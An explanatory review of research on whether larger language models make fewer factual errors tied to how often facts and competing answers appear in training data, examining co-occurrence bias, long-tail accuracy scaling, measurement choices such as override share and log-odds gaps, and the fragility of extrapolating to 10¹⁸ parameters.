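# Do larger language models make fewer or more factual errors caused by word and fact frequency?

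## Frequency-driven errors and the ways to measure the effect of scale

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Developers train it on very large collections of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next become more probable. The model learns facts from this text, and it learns repeated facts far more reliably than those that appear only once or twice. A frequency-driven error is a wrong factual answer that occurs because the correct fact is rare in the training data or a competing answer is common there. Published studies disagree about whether larger models make fewer such errors, partly because they measure different things under similar names.

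### How a model learns a fact

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) formally defines a fact as a set of contexts that all lead to one target token. For example, "Gracie Tessa Howell's birth year is" and "Gracie Tessa Howell came to this world in the year" both lead to "1946". Each time such a context appears in training, the model gives "1946" some probability, and the training program computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.7 at 50%. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. A fact that appears 10,000 times gets 10,000 of these adjustments, while a fact that appears twice gets two, with many adjustments towards other things in between.

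Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *LensLapse*, show this process in Pythia-70M, a small model with published copies saved throughout training. They tested the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" on 38 of these copies. The probability of "Tokyo" stayed near zero for about the first 1,000 steps, and "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000. Very early in training, the model predicted mostly common tokens. At step 64, the comma, the colon, the line break, "the" and "and" made up 67% of the top predictions the tool read across all layers and positions of 16 test prompts.

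Even for the capital of Japan, "Tokyo" ranked first in only 10 of the 38 copies of Pythia-70M. It was behind for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000 and finished with a probability of about 8%. The probability of "the", which is grammatical but doesn't name the capital, rose in the middle of training and then fell. Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about modern models, but the same competition between a common continuation and the right one appears in nearly every experiment on this subject.

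### Why fact frequencies are so uneven

Word counts in natural text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the count of the *k*th most common word is proportional to 1/*k*. Names and facts show a similar pattern. Suppose a collection of text contains 100,000 different facts, follows the law exactly, and mentions its most common fact 100,000 times. Then the tenth most common fact appears 10,000 times, the thousandth 100 times, and the last once. The top ten facts account for 24% of all mentions. The rarest 90,000 facts, known as the long tail, account for 19%, and each appears at most ten times.

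Real training data are about as lopsided. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the training text of OLMo-2, an open family of models. Even Luxembourg is very well documented compared with most named things. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) found more than 7 million different entities in the text of English Wikipedia. They classed 0.3% of these as high-frequency and the rest as medium- or low-frequency.

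### The correct fact and its competitor

Two different frequencies can produce an error, and studies do not always keep them apart.

Researchers usually estimate the frequency of the correct fact with a co-occurrence count, the number of training documents in which the subject and the answer both appear. Using a model with 1 billion parameters, Gottesman and colleagues compared co-occurrence, counted over chunks of documents, with counts of the subject alone, counts of the answer alone, and Wikipedia page views. Co-occurrence tracked the model's accuracy best. It is still an imperfect measure, because a document can mention both the subject and the answer without stating how they are related.

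The other is the frequency of a competing answer. Chan and colleagues give the example of asking whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France is mentioned 211.5 million times in the training text and Brazil only 67.3 million times. A model that chooses the country mentioned more often will answer France. Brazil is also a common word, so a shortage of text about Brazil cannot explain the mistake. Early in training, models did rely on how often each option was mentioned. At the first public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, relative frequency was the best predictor of the model's choice in 15 of 18 versions of the task.

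A competitor can also be common in two ways. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) writes the frequency of an entity *k* together with a task *t* as a product:

π(*k*, *t*) = π(*k*) · π(*t* | *k*)

The first factor is how often the entity appears, and the second is how often the task comes up given that the entity appears. A large value of either can make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contrast with films. When asked who directed an obscure film, a model may name a famous director who had nothing to do with it, or it may name the film's producer, who appears alongside the film in many documents. Frequency causes both errors, but counting famous names would catch the first and could easily miss the second.

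### What "scale" means

A "larger model" usually means one with more parameters. If the training text stays the same, each fact appears as often as before, and only what the network can do with that text changes.

Scale can also mean more training tokens, and it matters whether the extra tokens are new text or repeats. Gottesman and colleagues trained models on the same Wikipedia text for one, two, four and six passes, which raised the total from 3.6 billion to 21.6 billion tokens without adding any facts. New text raises the counts of facts already present and adds missing facts, most of which will be rare. It may also help indirectly. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of rare words rather than facts, models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models trained on 10 million, even when the words had the same count in both collections, plausibly because a model that has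 learned everything else better can learn more from each rare example.

Developers usually increase model size and training data together. *LongTail-Swap* notes that increasing either one while holding the other fixed helps the tail, but that the combined effect is unclear. On the country-area task, Chan and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model moved to genuine comparison after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion, while the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never did. The two effects are easy to confuse, because someone who compared only the finished models would credit size, while someone who looked only at the largest model's checkpoints would credit data.

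### Three measures

*Rare-fact accuracy* is the share of questions about rare facts that a model answers correctly. It is the measure closest to what a user cares about, but there is no agreed threshold for "rare". *Head-to-Tail* (2023) divides entities by their share of total popularity. In its example of 12 entities, one holds the first third of all popularity, three hold the next third, and the remaining eight are the tail. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, set the threshold at 1,024 sentences, and Gottesman and colleagues set it at 100 chunks of text.

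The border can change the answer. Both groups trained models of different sizes on Wikipedia. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on rare facts, while Gottesman and colleagues found that growth from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped frequent facts and had little effect on the tail. A fact with 500 mentions is rare in one study and frequent in the other. (The tests differ too: Christoph and colleagues had models rank a list of possible answers, and Gottesman and colleagues had them complete a sentence.)

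The *frequency gap* is the difference between accuracy on frequent facts and accuracy on rare ones. It can be measured in percentage points or in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Log-odds matter because a small change in percentage points near 100% can be a large change in the error rate. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points but removes nine errors in ten.

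Whether the accuracy gap between frequent and rare facts narrows or widens as a model improves can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose a model improves from 90% to 99% on frequent facts and from 50% to 70% on rare ones. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 29, but in log-odds it grows from 2.2 to 3.7, because the model removed nine-tenths of its errors on frequent facts and only two-fifths of its errors on rare ones.

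Christoph and colleagues trained four kinds of network, each in a small and a medium size, on the same text of about 5 billion tokens. The table gives the networks' measured accuracies and the gaps calculated from them. Each arrow runs from the small model to the medium one.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Rare-fact accuracy | Frequent-fact accuracy | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
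| GPT-2 | 209 → 355 | 26.2% → 28.6% | 83.4% → 87.5% | 57.2 → 58.9 | 2.65 → 2.86 |
| LLaMA | 208 → 360 | 29.1% → 32.7% | 88.7% → 85.4% | 59.6 → 52.7 | 2.95 → 2.49 |
| xLSTM | 247 → 406 | 26.4% → 29.0% | 79.4% → 82.2% | 53.0 → 53.2 | 2.37 → 2.43 |
| Mamba2 | 172 → 432 | 26.8% → 30.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% | 55.4 → 50.9 | 2.53 → 2.30 |

The larger model is more accurate on rare facts in every row. The gap between frequent and rare facts widens for GPT-2, hardly changes for xLSTM and narrows for the other two. Nearly half of the narrowing for LLaMA comes from the larger model doing worse on frequent facts. The models and the differences are small, so the direction of change in any one row is weak evidence.

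The *override share* looks only at wrong answers. It is the share of them in which the model gave a more frequent competitor of the correct answer. Because its denominator is the number of errors, it can rise while errors fall. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions about rare facts:

| | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 900 | 500 |
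| – popular competitor | 360 | 350 |
| – anything else | 540 | 150 |
| Override share | 40% | 70% |

The large model answers five times as many questions correctly, but its override share is also much higher, at 70%. The number of popular wrong answers barely changed, from 360 to 350, so almost all the improvement came from a fall in other errors. If accuracy on frequent facts rose from 80% to 95% at the same time, the frequency gap would fall from 70 points to 45. One paper could therefore report that scale helps with rare facts, and another that scale makes models more prone to popular mistakes, with both describing these two models. The 70% is useful for describing the errors that remain, but it isn't evidence that frequency-driven errors have become more common.

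In a test of real models, Ni and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, who directed each of about 11,000 films. Accuracy was 21% at 7 billion parameters, 47% at 14 billion and 44% at 32 billion. Of the wrong answers, 56%, 48% and 55% respectively named someone more popular than the true director, which is roughly 44%, 25% and 31% of all questions. Neither share rose or fell steadily with model size.

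Those figures also need a baseline. A wrong name drawn at random from the list of correct directors would be more popular than the right one about half the time, so an override share near 50% is weak evidence that the models are more likely to give popular names. On a harder set of questions, about the birthplaces of basketball players, the share was well above that baseline, at between 69% and 79% for the five open models. The result depends even more on how frequency is measured. If an override counts only when the wrong name shares more Wikipedia documents with the film than the true director does, the share for the three Qwen2.5 models drops to between 4% and 6%. Ni and colleagues used Wikipedia and Wikidata because they had no access to the training data, so the true counts may differ.

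### Three candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed three causes for the errors on rare facts, and each implies something different about what happens as models grow.

The first account is that the bias is a fixed property of training on likelihood. The training penalty counts every occurrence, so models of any size are pulled most strongly towards whatever is common in similar contexts. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) takes this view of knowledge overshadowing, where a model ignores a rarer condition in a question and answers as if only the more common one were there. It calls the effect "a fundamental property of autoregressive language models", which are models that predict one token after another. If so, the frequency gap and the override share should persist or grow with model size, even for rare facts that the model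 has seen and has room to store.

The second is a capacity limit, a bound on how many facts a model of a given size can hold. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates this bound at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter model. The figure depends on repetition. According to the review of this work in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), a model needs about 1,000 exposures per fact to reach 2 bits per parameter and reaches only 1 bit with 100 exposures. When capacity is short, storing common facts first reduces the penalty most. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore expect each model to have a frequency threshold below which it fails to learn facts, and this threshold to fall as parameters increase. Accuracy on rare facts should then rise with model size, starting with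 the most frequent of them. The gap between common and rare facts can widen before it closes, because extra capacity in a small model goes to frequent facts first.

The third is a coverage gap, where the fact is absent or nearly absent from the training data. This matters for arbitrary facts, which a model can't derive from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the publication date of *The Shining*, which a model has to find in text, with the truth of 2.345754 < 8.754, which it can work out from the pattern of other numbers. If missing text is the cause, adding parameters should leave accuracy on the missing facts at the level of guessing, and only new text that contains those facts should raise it.

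| Explanation | More parameters, same text | More new text, same parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood training | Gap and override share persist or grow | Bias persists as long as the new text is equally lopsided |
| Capacity limit | Accuracy rises, moving down the tail | Little gain once the model is full |
| Coverage gap | No change for missing facts | Accuracy rises for the facts that the new text supplies |

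The most informative experiments train models with different numbers of parameters on the same text, where the frequency of each fact is known. Comparisons between commercial releases rarely meet these conditions. When a new model is larger and has also trained on more text, its greater capacity to store facts and its wider exposure to them explain a rise in rare-fact accuracy equally well.

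## The 2023 finding that co-occurrence bias remains in larger models

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, concluded that co-occurrence bias "remains despite scaling up model sizes or finetuning". They use the term for a model's tendency to answer with a word that often appears in the same documents as the subject, even when another word is correct. Their data support only part of that conclusion, because although accuracy rose with co-occurrence at every size they tested, they counted how often a model chose a more frequent word over the correct one in only one model.

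### The questions and the counts

The questions came from the LAMA probe, a 2019 test of the facts language models can recall. Kang and Choi used its LAMA-TREx portion, which covers 41 relations such as "place of birth", "capital" and "owned by". Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, for example Canada, capital, Ottawa. A template turns this into the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", and the test leaves off the last word. The model gets the question right if it ranks "Ottawa" above every other permitted word. Kang and Choi used 8,856 facts for testing and another 20,662 for fine-tuning, which is short extra training on a specific task.

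Kang and Choi tested GPT-Neo with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion. These are open models built to resemble GPT-3, and all four were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. Because the Pile is public, Kang and Choi could count co-occurrences in it directly.

A model asked to continue "The capital of Canada is" may write "the", so the study restricted the permitted answers. The loosest setting removed only stopwords (function words such as "the" and "a"). A narrower one allowed only words that were the correct answer to some question in the dataset. The tightest allowed only correct answers from the same relation, so a question about a birthplace could only be answered with a birthplace.

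Two details of the design affect what "rare" means here. Every correct answer had to be a single entry in the vocabularies of all the tested models, which favors common words such as "Detroit" and "Nokia". A "rare" fact in this test is therefore usually a common word that seldom appears with a particular subject. Kang and Choi also sorted facts by a ratio, not by the raw count:

P(answer | subject) = documents containing both ÷ documents containing the subject

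Someone who appears in only two documents, both of which mention Detroit, gets the maximum value of 1, although two documents are very little to learn from. A company that appears in 100,000 documents, 5,000 of which name its owner, gets 0.05. A low value means that a fact is weakly associated with its subject, and many facts with low values are not rare in absolute terms.

### Accuracy by model size

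Without fine-tuning, the larger models answered more questions correctly in all three settings. Narrowing the set of candidate answers also raised accuracy, so some errors came from choosing the wrong type of word. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose substantially, and model size and answer set made little difference on the test questions. Part of the larger models' original advantage may therefore have come from handling the question format better, not from storing more facts.

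Accuracy fell as P(answer | subject) fell at every model size, with and without fine-tuning. Kang and Choi saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI has not released the training data for these models, so they used counts from the Pile instead. The three models also differ from GPT-J in their training, so comparing them with GPT-J is a weak test of the effect of size alone.

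Kang and Choi then tried answering the questions without a language model. For each question, they chose the permitted word that shared the most documents with the subject, ignoring the relation. In the most restrictive setting, this method recovered about 60% of the facts, about the same as GPT-J. A score of 60% on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the questions. *BEAR* (2024), the later probe that Christoph and colleagues used, corrects two related weaknesses of LAMA: some answers are correct far more often than others, and some names give the answer away. Models score lower on BEAR than on the same relations in LAMA.

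The equal scores don't mean that GPT-J ranks co-occurrence counts. A program that always picks the word sharing the most documents with the subject is wrong only when the correct answer shares fewer, so its override share would be 100%. GPT-J's was 38%. In the other 62% of its errors, its answer shared no more documents with the subject than the correct answer did.

### Errors in which a more frequent word won

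Kang and Choi list five such errors by GPT-J, with the number of Pile documents that each answer shares with the subject:

| Question | Correct answer | GPT-J's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
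| Where is Were Ilu? | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

(The paper's best-known example, in which a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada, is hypothetical, and so are its counts.)

These cases differ. Tim Mitchell is a common name, so the 246 documents probably concern several people. Nokia and Bell Labs appear together in 1,744 documents, so the model had plenty of text to learn from, although much of it may date from before Nokia owned the laboratory.

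The override share rose as the correct answer became less closely associated with the subject, from 0% in the group with the strongest association to 95% in the group with the weakest. Kang and Choi took this as evidence that the bias does more harm when models have to recall rare facts.

### What chance would produce

Some of that rise would occur even if frequency had no effect on a model's answers. Suppose a question allows 101 cities and a model that gets it wrong picks one of the 100 wrong cities at random. If the correct city ranks 11th by co-occurrence, ten wrong cities rank above it, so the expected override share is 10%. At rank 81, it is 80%. For a correct answer ranked *r* among *n* candidates, the chance baseline is (*r* − 1) / (*n* − 1). Kang and Choi did not compare their figures with such a baseline.

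Their results allow a rough check of the rise. The words that GPT-J wrongly chose had an average P(answer | subject) of 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.29, and the average differed only modestly between groups. The check below relies on the assumption that these values follow the same distribution however closely the correct answer is associated with the subject. The last column uses a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with that mean and standard deviation. It gives the fraction of wrong answers that would have a higher P(answer | subject) than the average correct answer in each group.

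| Correct answer, mean P | GPT-J's wrong answer, mean P | Measured override share | Share expected from one fixed distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 42% | 42% |
| 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% | 62% |
| 0.09 | 0.29 | 70% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 85% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% | 93% |

The fixed distribution reproduces nearly the whole rise. The top row had to be 0%, because the correct answer appears in every document that mentions the subject and no other word can have a higher count. In lower rows, the correct answer appears in a smaller share of those documents, so a wrong answer is more likely to have a higher count, even though GPT-J's wrong answers stay much the same. The rise is therefore not evidence that GPT-J relies more on frequent words when a fact is rare.

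The level of the figures is more interesting than the rise. On average, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared in about a third of the documents that mention the subject, which is probably far more than a random candidate would. But words such as "London" and "France" appear in many documents on almost any subject, so a model that names a famous city when it lacks the answer would produce similar figures without having learned any link between Tim Mitchell and London.

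Swapping the wrong answers between questions about the same relation could separate these possibilities. If GPT-J prefers its wrong answer for Tim Mitchell to Detroit no more often than it prefers its wrong answers for other people to Detroit, general popularity is enough to explain the error. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) takes another approach and varies the competing answer directly in multiple-choice questions.

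The word "override" is also a problem because it implies that the model had learned the correct fact. Kang and Choi counted every wrong answer with a higher co-occurrence count than the right one, whether or not GPT-J had learned the right one. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) is better designed to separate these cases. When a model compares two entities, such as two mountains, the researchers also extract the number it gives for each. They can then check whether those numbers imply the right answer, separately from whether the more popular entity is the right one.

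### Whether the bias remains as models grow

Kang and Choi's evidence on size is a set of accuracy curves that slope in the same direction for every model. They did not quantify the slopes, so their result does not show whether the frequency gap shrank, grew or stayed the same between 125 million and 6 billion parameters.

Accuracy can also keep rising with fact frequency when frequent words don't override correct answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about frequent facts and 60% of those about rare ones, and picks a permitted word at random when it doesn't know. It has a frequency gap of 30 points but no preference for frequent competitors. Limited capacity or missing text could produce such a gap as easily as a preference for common words could. To show that overriding remains in larger models, Kang and Choi would have needed to count overriding errors in the three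 GPT-Neo models as well, and to compare each count with chance.

Ni and colleagues come closest to doing this across several sizes, though they use Wikipedia counts and have no chance baseline. On questions about who performed a song, the override share based on shared documents was 9.5%, 9.3% and 9.1% for the three Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest. On questions about basketball players' birthplaces, the share was 47%, 45% and 41%, or about 45%, 42% and 37% of all questions. Neither result shows overriding getting worse with size. The decline for basketball is weak evidence of improvement, because the models answered only 4% to 8% of these questions correctly and a player often shares just a few documents with their birthplace.

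Their results on confidence are less encouraging. Among wrong answers about films, the models tended to be more confident in those that appeared in more documents with the film, after controlling for the popularity of the film and of the answer. The correlation was 0.20 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.23 in the largest. Increasing model size did not reduce confidence in wrong answers that are strongly associated with the subject.

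### Fine-tuning on the facts themselves

The fine-tuning experiment gives more evidence about the cause. Kang and Choi trained each model for three passes on the 20,662 facts they had set aside, then tested it on the same facts. All but the smallest model had memorised most of them, but the models still did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appeared together in the Pile.

Missing pretraining text alone can't explain this, since fine-tuning supplied it. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation for the models that could store most of the set. More likely, pretraining gave the models strong word associations that three passes of fine-tuning could not fully reverse. A correct word that starts at a probability of 0.1% has much further to rise than one that starts at 30%. The strongly associated facts also had an advantage because the models could already recall many of them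 before fine-tuning.

That explanation fits a permanent bias and slow learning equally well. Kang and Choi report only three passes, and ten or thirty might have closed the gap. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) offer a related explanation in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They argue that fine-tuning on a small amount of text teaches facts poorly because models tend to learn which words appear together instead of the relation between them.

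Kang and Choi also tried to reduce the bias by removing the facts with the highest P(answer | subject) from the fine-tuning set. With half of the set removed, GPT-J did better on rare facts than a version trained on a random half, and worse on frequent ones. However, they scored both versions on the full original set, and the targeted removal had kept most of the rare facts, while random removal had kept only about half. The targeted version may have done better on rare facts only because it had seen more of the answers. On new facts, the two versions performed about equally well.

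### Later studies with known training data

Studies from 2025 confirm that accuracy correlates with co-occurrence in newer models, but they mostly do not repeat the count of overrides. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They counted documents in its actual training text. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the chance of correct recall was 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training and 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

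That correlation combines all 12 languages, and English facts are the most frequent and the ones the model most often gets right. Within English, the best simple rule was to predict success whenever the subject and answer appeared together in at least 108 documents. This rule was right for 82% of the facts, hardly better than always predicting success, since OLMo-7B answers about 80% of the English questions correctly. Frequency was more informative in languages such as Greek and Japanese, where the model answered fewer questions correctly. The study covers only one model size, so it can't show how size changes the effect of frequency.

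*Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) is a closer replication. It tested three models trained for the study on 1.5 trillion tokens, with 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion. The test covered 12,468 facts from 15 relations, with 20 wordings for each relation. Co-occurrence accounted for 71% of the variation in accuracy at 1.1 billion parameters, 68% at 1.6 billion, 75% at 7 billion and 69% at 13 billion. The link persists over a twelvefold increase in size, with no clear trend. These percentages measure how closely accuracy follows frequency, not the size of the accuracy gap between common and rare facts, so every rare fact could become easier to recall while the percentage stayed the same.

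The same researchers got better predictions, between 78% and 84%, from a measure that also penalises common subjects and answers. For example, they suggest that a model may recall NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's, even if each company appears with its headquarters in the same number of documents, because "Apple" appears in many other contexts. This supports Kang and Choi's view that competition matters as well as exposure.

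To account for model size, they scaled this measure to between 0 and 1 and raised it to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters in billions. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.47 for the largest, while a score of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.89. The adjustment improved predictions most for the two smallest models. Under this formula, increasing model size helps moderately associated facts more than strongly associated ones, but the researchers chose the formula in advance and did not test it against alternatives.

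*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines wrong answers from Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned versions, 16% to 47% of wrong answers occurred even though the model had assigned substantial probability to the correct answer, and this share rose with model size. The study did not sort questions by frequency, and a larger share does not necessarily mean more errors. Still, the result suggests that competition between answers accounts for a larger share of the errors in larger models.

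*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests how much of that competition comes from word frequency. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal state that tracks how common each token is, and removed it just before the model chose its answer. The choice shifted towards rarer tokens, but the correct one ranked first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of the failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after a random change of the same size. General word frequency alone therefore accounts for few of these errors. The experiment did not remove the association between a particular subject and a particular wrong answer, which is what Kang and Choi's counts measure.

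## Accuracy on rarely documented facts as models grow

Kang and Choi's accuracy curves don't show how quickly larger models improve on rare facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this for models whose training text they could search. They found that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with model size, but so slowly that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. The steady rise has held up, but the parameter estimate extrapolates a trend from a narrow range of model sizes to one far larger.

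### Counting the documents behind a fact

The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard sets of questions with short factual answers. To estimate how many training documents could have taught a model each answer, Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. This took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. They then counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

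To check the method, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one of the counted documents for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, which gives a precision of about 60%. By the stricter standard, a fact with 30 "relevant" documents may have only about ten that state it. They also discarded questions with a count of zero, because they thought the linker had probably made an error. This is reasonable, but it also removes facts that really were missing from the training text, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle such facts.

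"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" reports tests of two main model families: BLOOM, a set of open multilingual models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, whose models go up to 20 billion. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B rose from 25% for questions with about 10 relevant documents in the training data to above 55% for those with about 10,000. Even on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as BLOOM-560M.

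The evidence suggests that models do worse on questions about rare facts because they have trouble recalling the facts, not because the questions are harder. Human annotators who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed roughly the same trend when Kandpal and colleagues put the right paragraph in the prompt.

### Deleting the documents and training again

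Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether relevant documents in the training data cause higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They took 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest.

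The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, and the difference between them was small.

This supports a causal reading, because the questions are the same and the main change is in the training text. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that probably explains little of the drop in accuracy on well-documented facts. A third model, trained without a random 30% of C4, would have shown how much. A bigger limitation is that the first model already failed on most rare facts, so it had little accuracy to lose. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that documents matter for common facts, but only weak evidence about rare ones. It also compares all the documents with none, so it can't show what going from 10 documents to 100 would add.

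### How a straight line leads to 10¹⁸ parameters

For the scaling estimate, Kandpal and colleagues took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size. The points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.98, which means that the line accounts for 98% of the variation. Such a line has the form

accuracy = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(parameters)

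so each tenfold increase in size adds the same *b* percentage points. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line until it reached the accuracy of human annotators, or of a strong supervised system. That took more than 10¹⁸ parameters (one quintillion), over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction instead gives one quadrillion, or 10¹⁵, as an example of the size needed. The larger figure appears alongside the fitted line.

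A made-up example shows how estimates like this are calculated. If accuracy on rare facts is 5% at 560 million parameters and 20% at 176 billion, it has risen 15 points over about 2.5 tenfold increases in size, or about 6 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 40 more points needed to reach 60% would take about 6.7 more tenfold increases, or a model with about 8 × 10¹⁷ parameters. The estimate is very sensitive to the rate of improvement. At 8 points per tenfold increase, the model would need only about 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters.

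### Why the extrapolation is fragile

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) makes this point about five Romanian-language models trained on the same text. Their accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose by 19.6 points per tenfold increase in size and reached 65.0% at 6 billion parameters. At that rate, it would pass 100% at roughly 370 billion parameters.

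Accuracy could instead follow an S-shaped curve, which is a straight line in log-odds. In the made-up example, an S-curve through the same two points reaches 60% at about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than on the straight line. The high R² doesn't rule out the S-curve, because a straight line would still fit with an R² of 0.975 if accuracy followed this S-curve exactly at BLOOM's six sizes.

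Later studies have used S-curves. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), each level of obscurity has its own S-curve, and only the average of these curves looks like a straight line. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve to both model size and topic frequency. By their formula, a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to recall one rare topic well. The best models of 2026 already answer many obscure questions, and Li roughly estimates that they have a few trillion parameters.

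The line is also fitted to very few points. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the family, lists five sizes between 0.56 and 7.1 billion parameters and a sixth at 176 billion. The largest model accounts for 68% of the squared spread in log size, so it largely determines the slope. In the example above, an error of two percentage points in its accuracy would change the required size about tenfold. Kandpal and colleagues found similar trends for GPT-Neo and on TriviaQA, but note that the required size differs between these settings.

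The BLOOM models also differ in how much training text they had for their size. The smaller models trained on 341 billion tokens and the largest, BLOOM-176B, on 366 billion, which is about one pass through their training collection, ROOTS. That is around 610 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 2 for the largest, which is very little text for its size. Gottesman and colleagues describe 170 million parameters as the best size for 3.6 billion tokens on a fixed computing budget, or about 21 tokens per parameter. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that the Qwen3 models reportedly trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as BLOOM.

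Extending the line assumes ever larger models trained on the same small amount of text. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model can store 2 bits per parameter, so one with about 6 trillion parameters could hold all 1.6 terabytes of ROOTS without compressing it. The extrapolated model is more than 150,000 times larger than that, so a lack of capacity can't explain its errors. It would fail because it learns too little from a few mentions of a fact, or because the documents never state the answer. More training passes could help with the first problem, and Kandpal and colleagues suggest trying them.

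The human accuracy used as the target is also questionable, because the annotators could read the background text while BLOOM had to answer from memory. The figure of 10¹⁸ parameters is therefore an estimate of how large a model must be to match people who have the relevant text in front of them. Few people could answer many of these questions without that text, so the estimate is not a forecast of when models will know as much as people do.

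### Whether more web text would help

Kandpal and colleagues also expected a moderate increase in data, such as five times as much text, to bring only small gains on rare facts. They doubted that more varied sources would help either, because different collections cover much the same facts. To compare coverage, they ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections (ROOTS, the Pile, C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia). The rank correlation between each pair of collections, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.87 and 0.97.

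This is good evidence that facts rarely documented in one collection tend to be rarely documented in the others. It is much weaker evidence about the value of more text, because a rank correlation doesn't measure amounts. If one collection had 100 times as many documents about every fact as another, their rank correlation would be exactly 1, but a model trained on the larger one would encounter each rare fact 100 times as often. Kandpal and colleagues' curves suggest that this would matter, since BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose about 30 points as the number of relevant documents increased a thousandfold.

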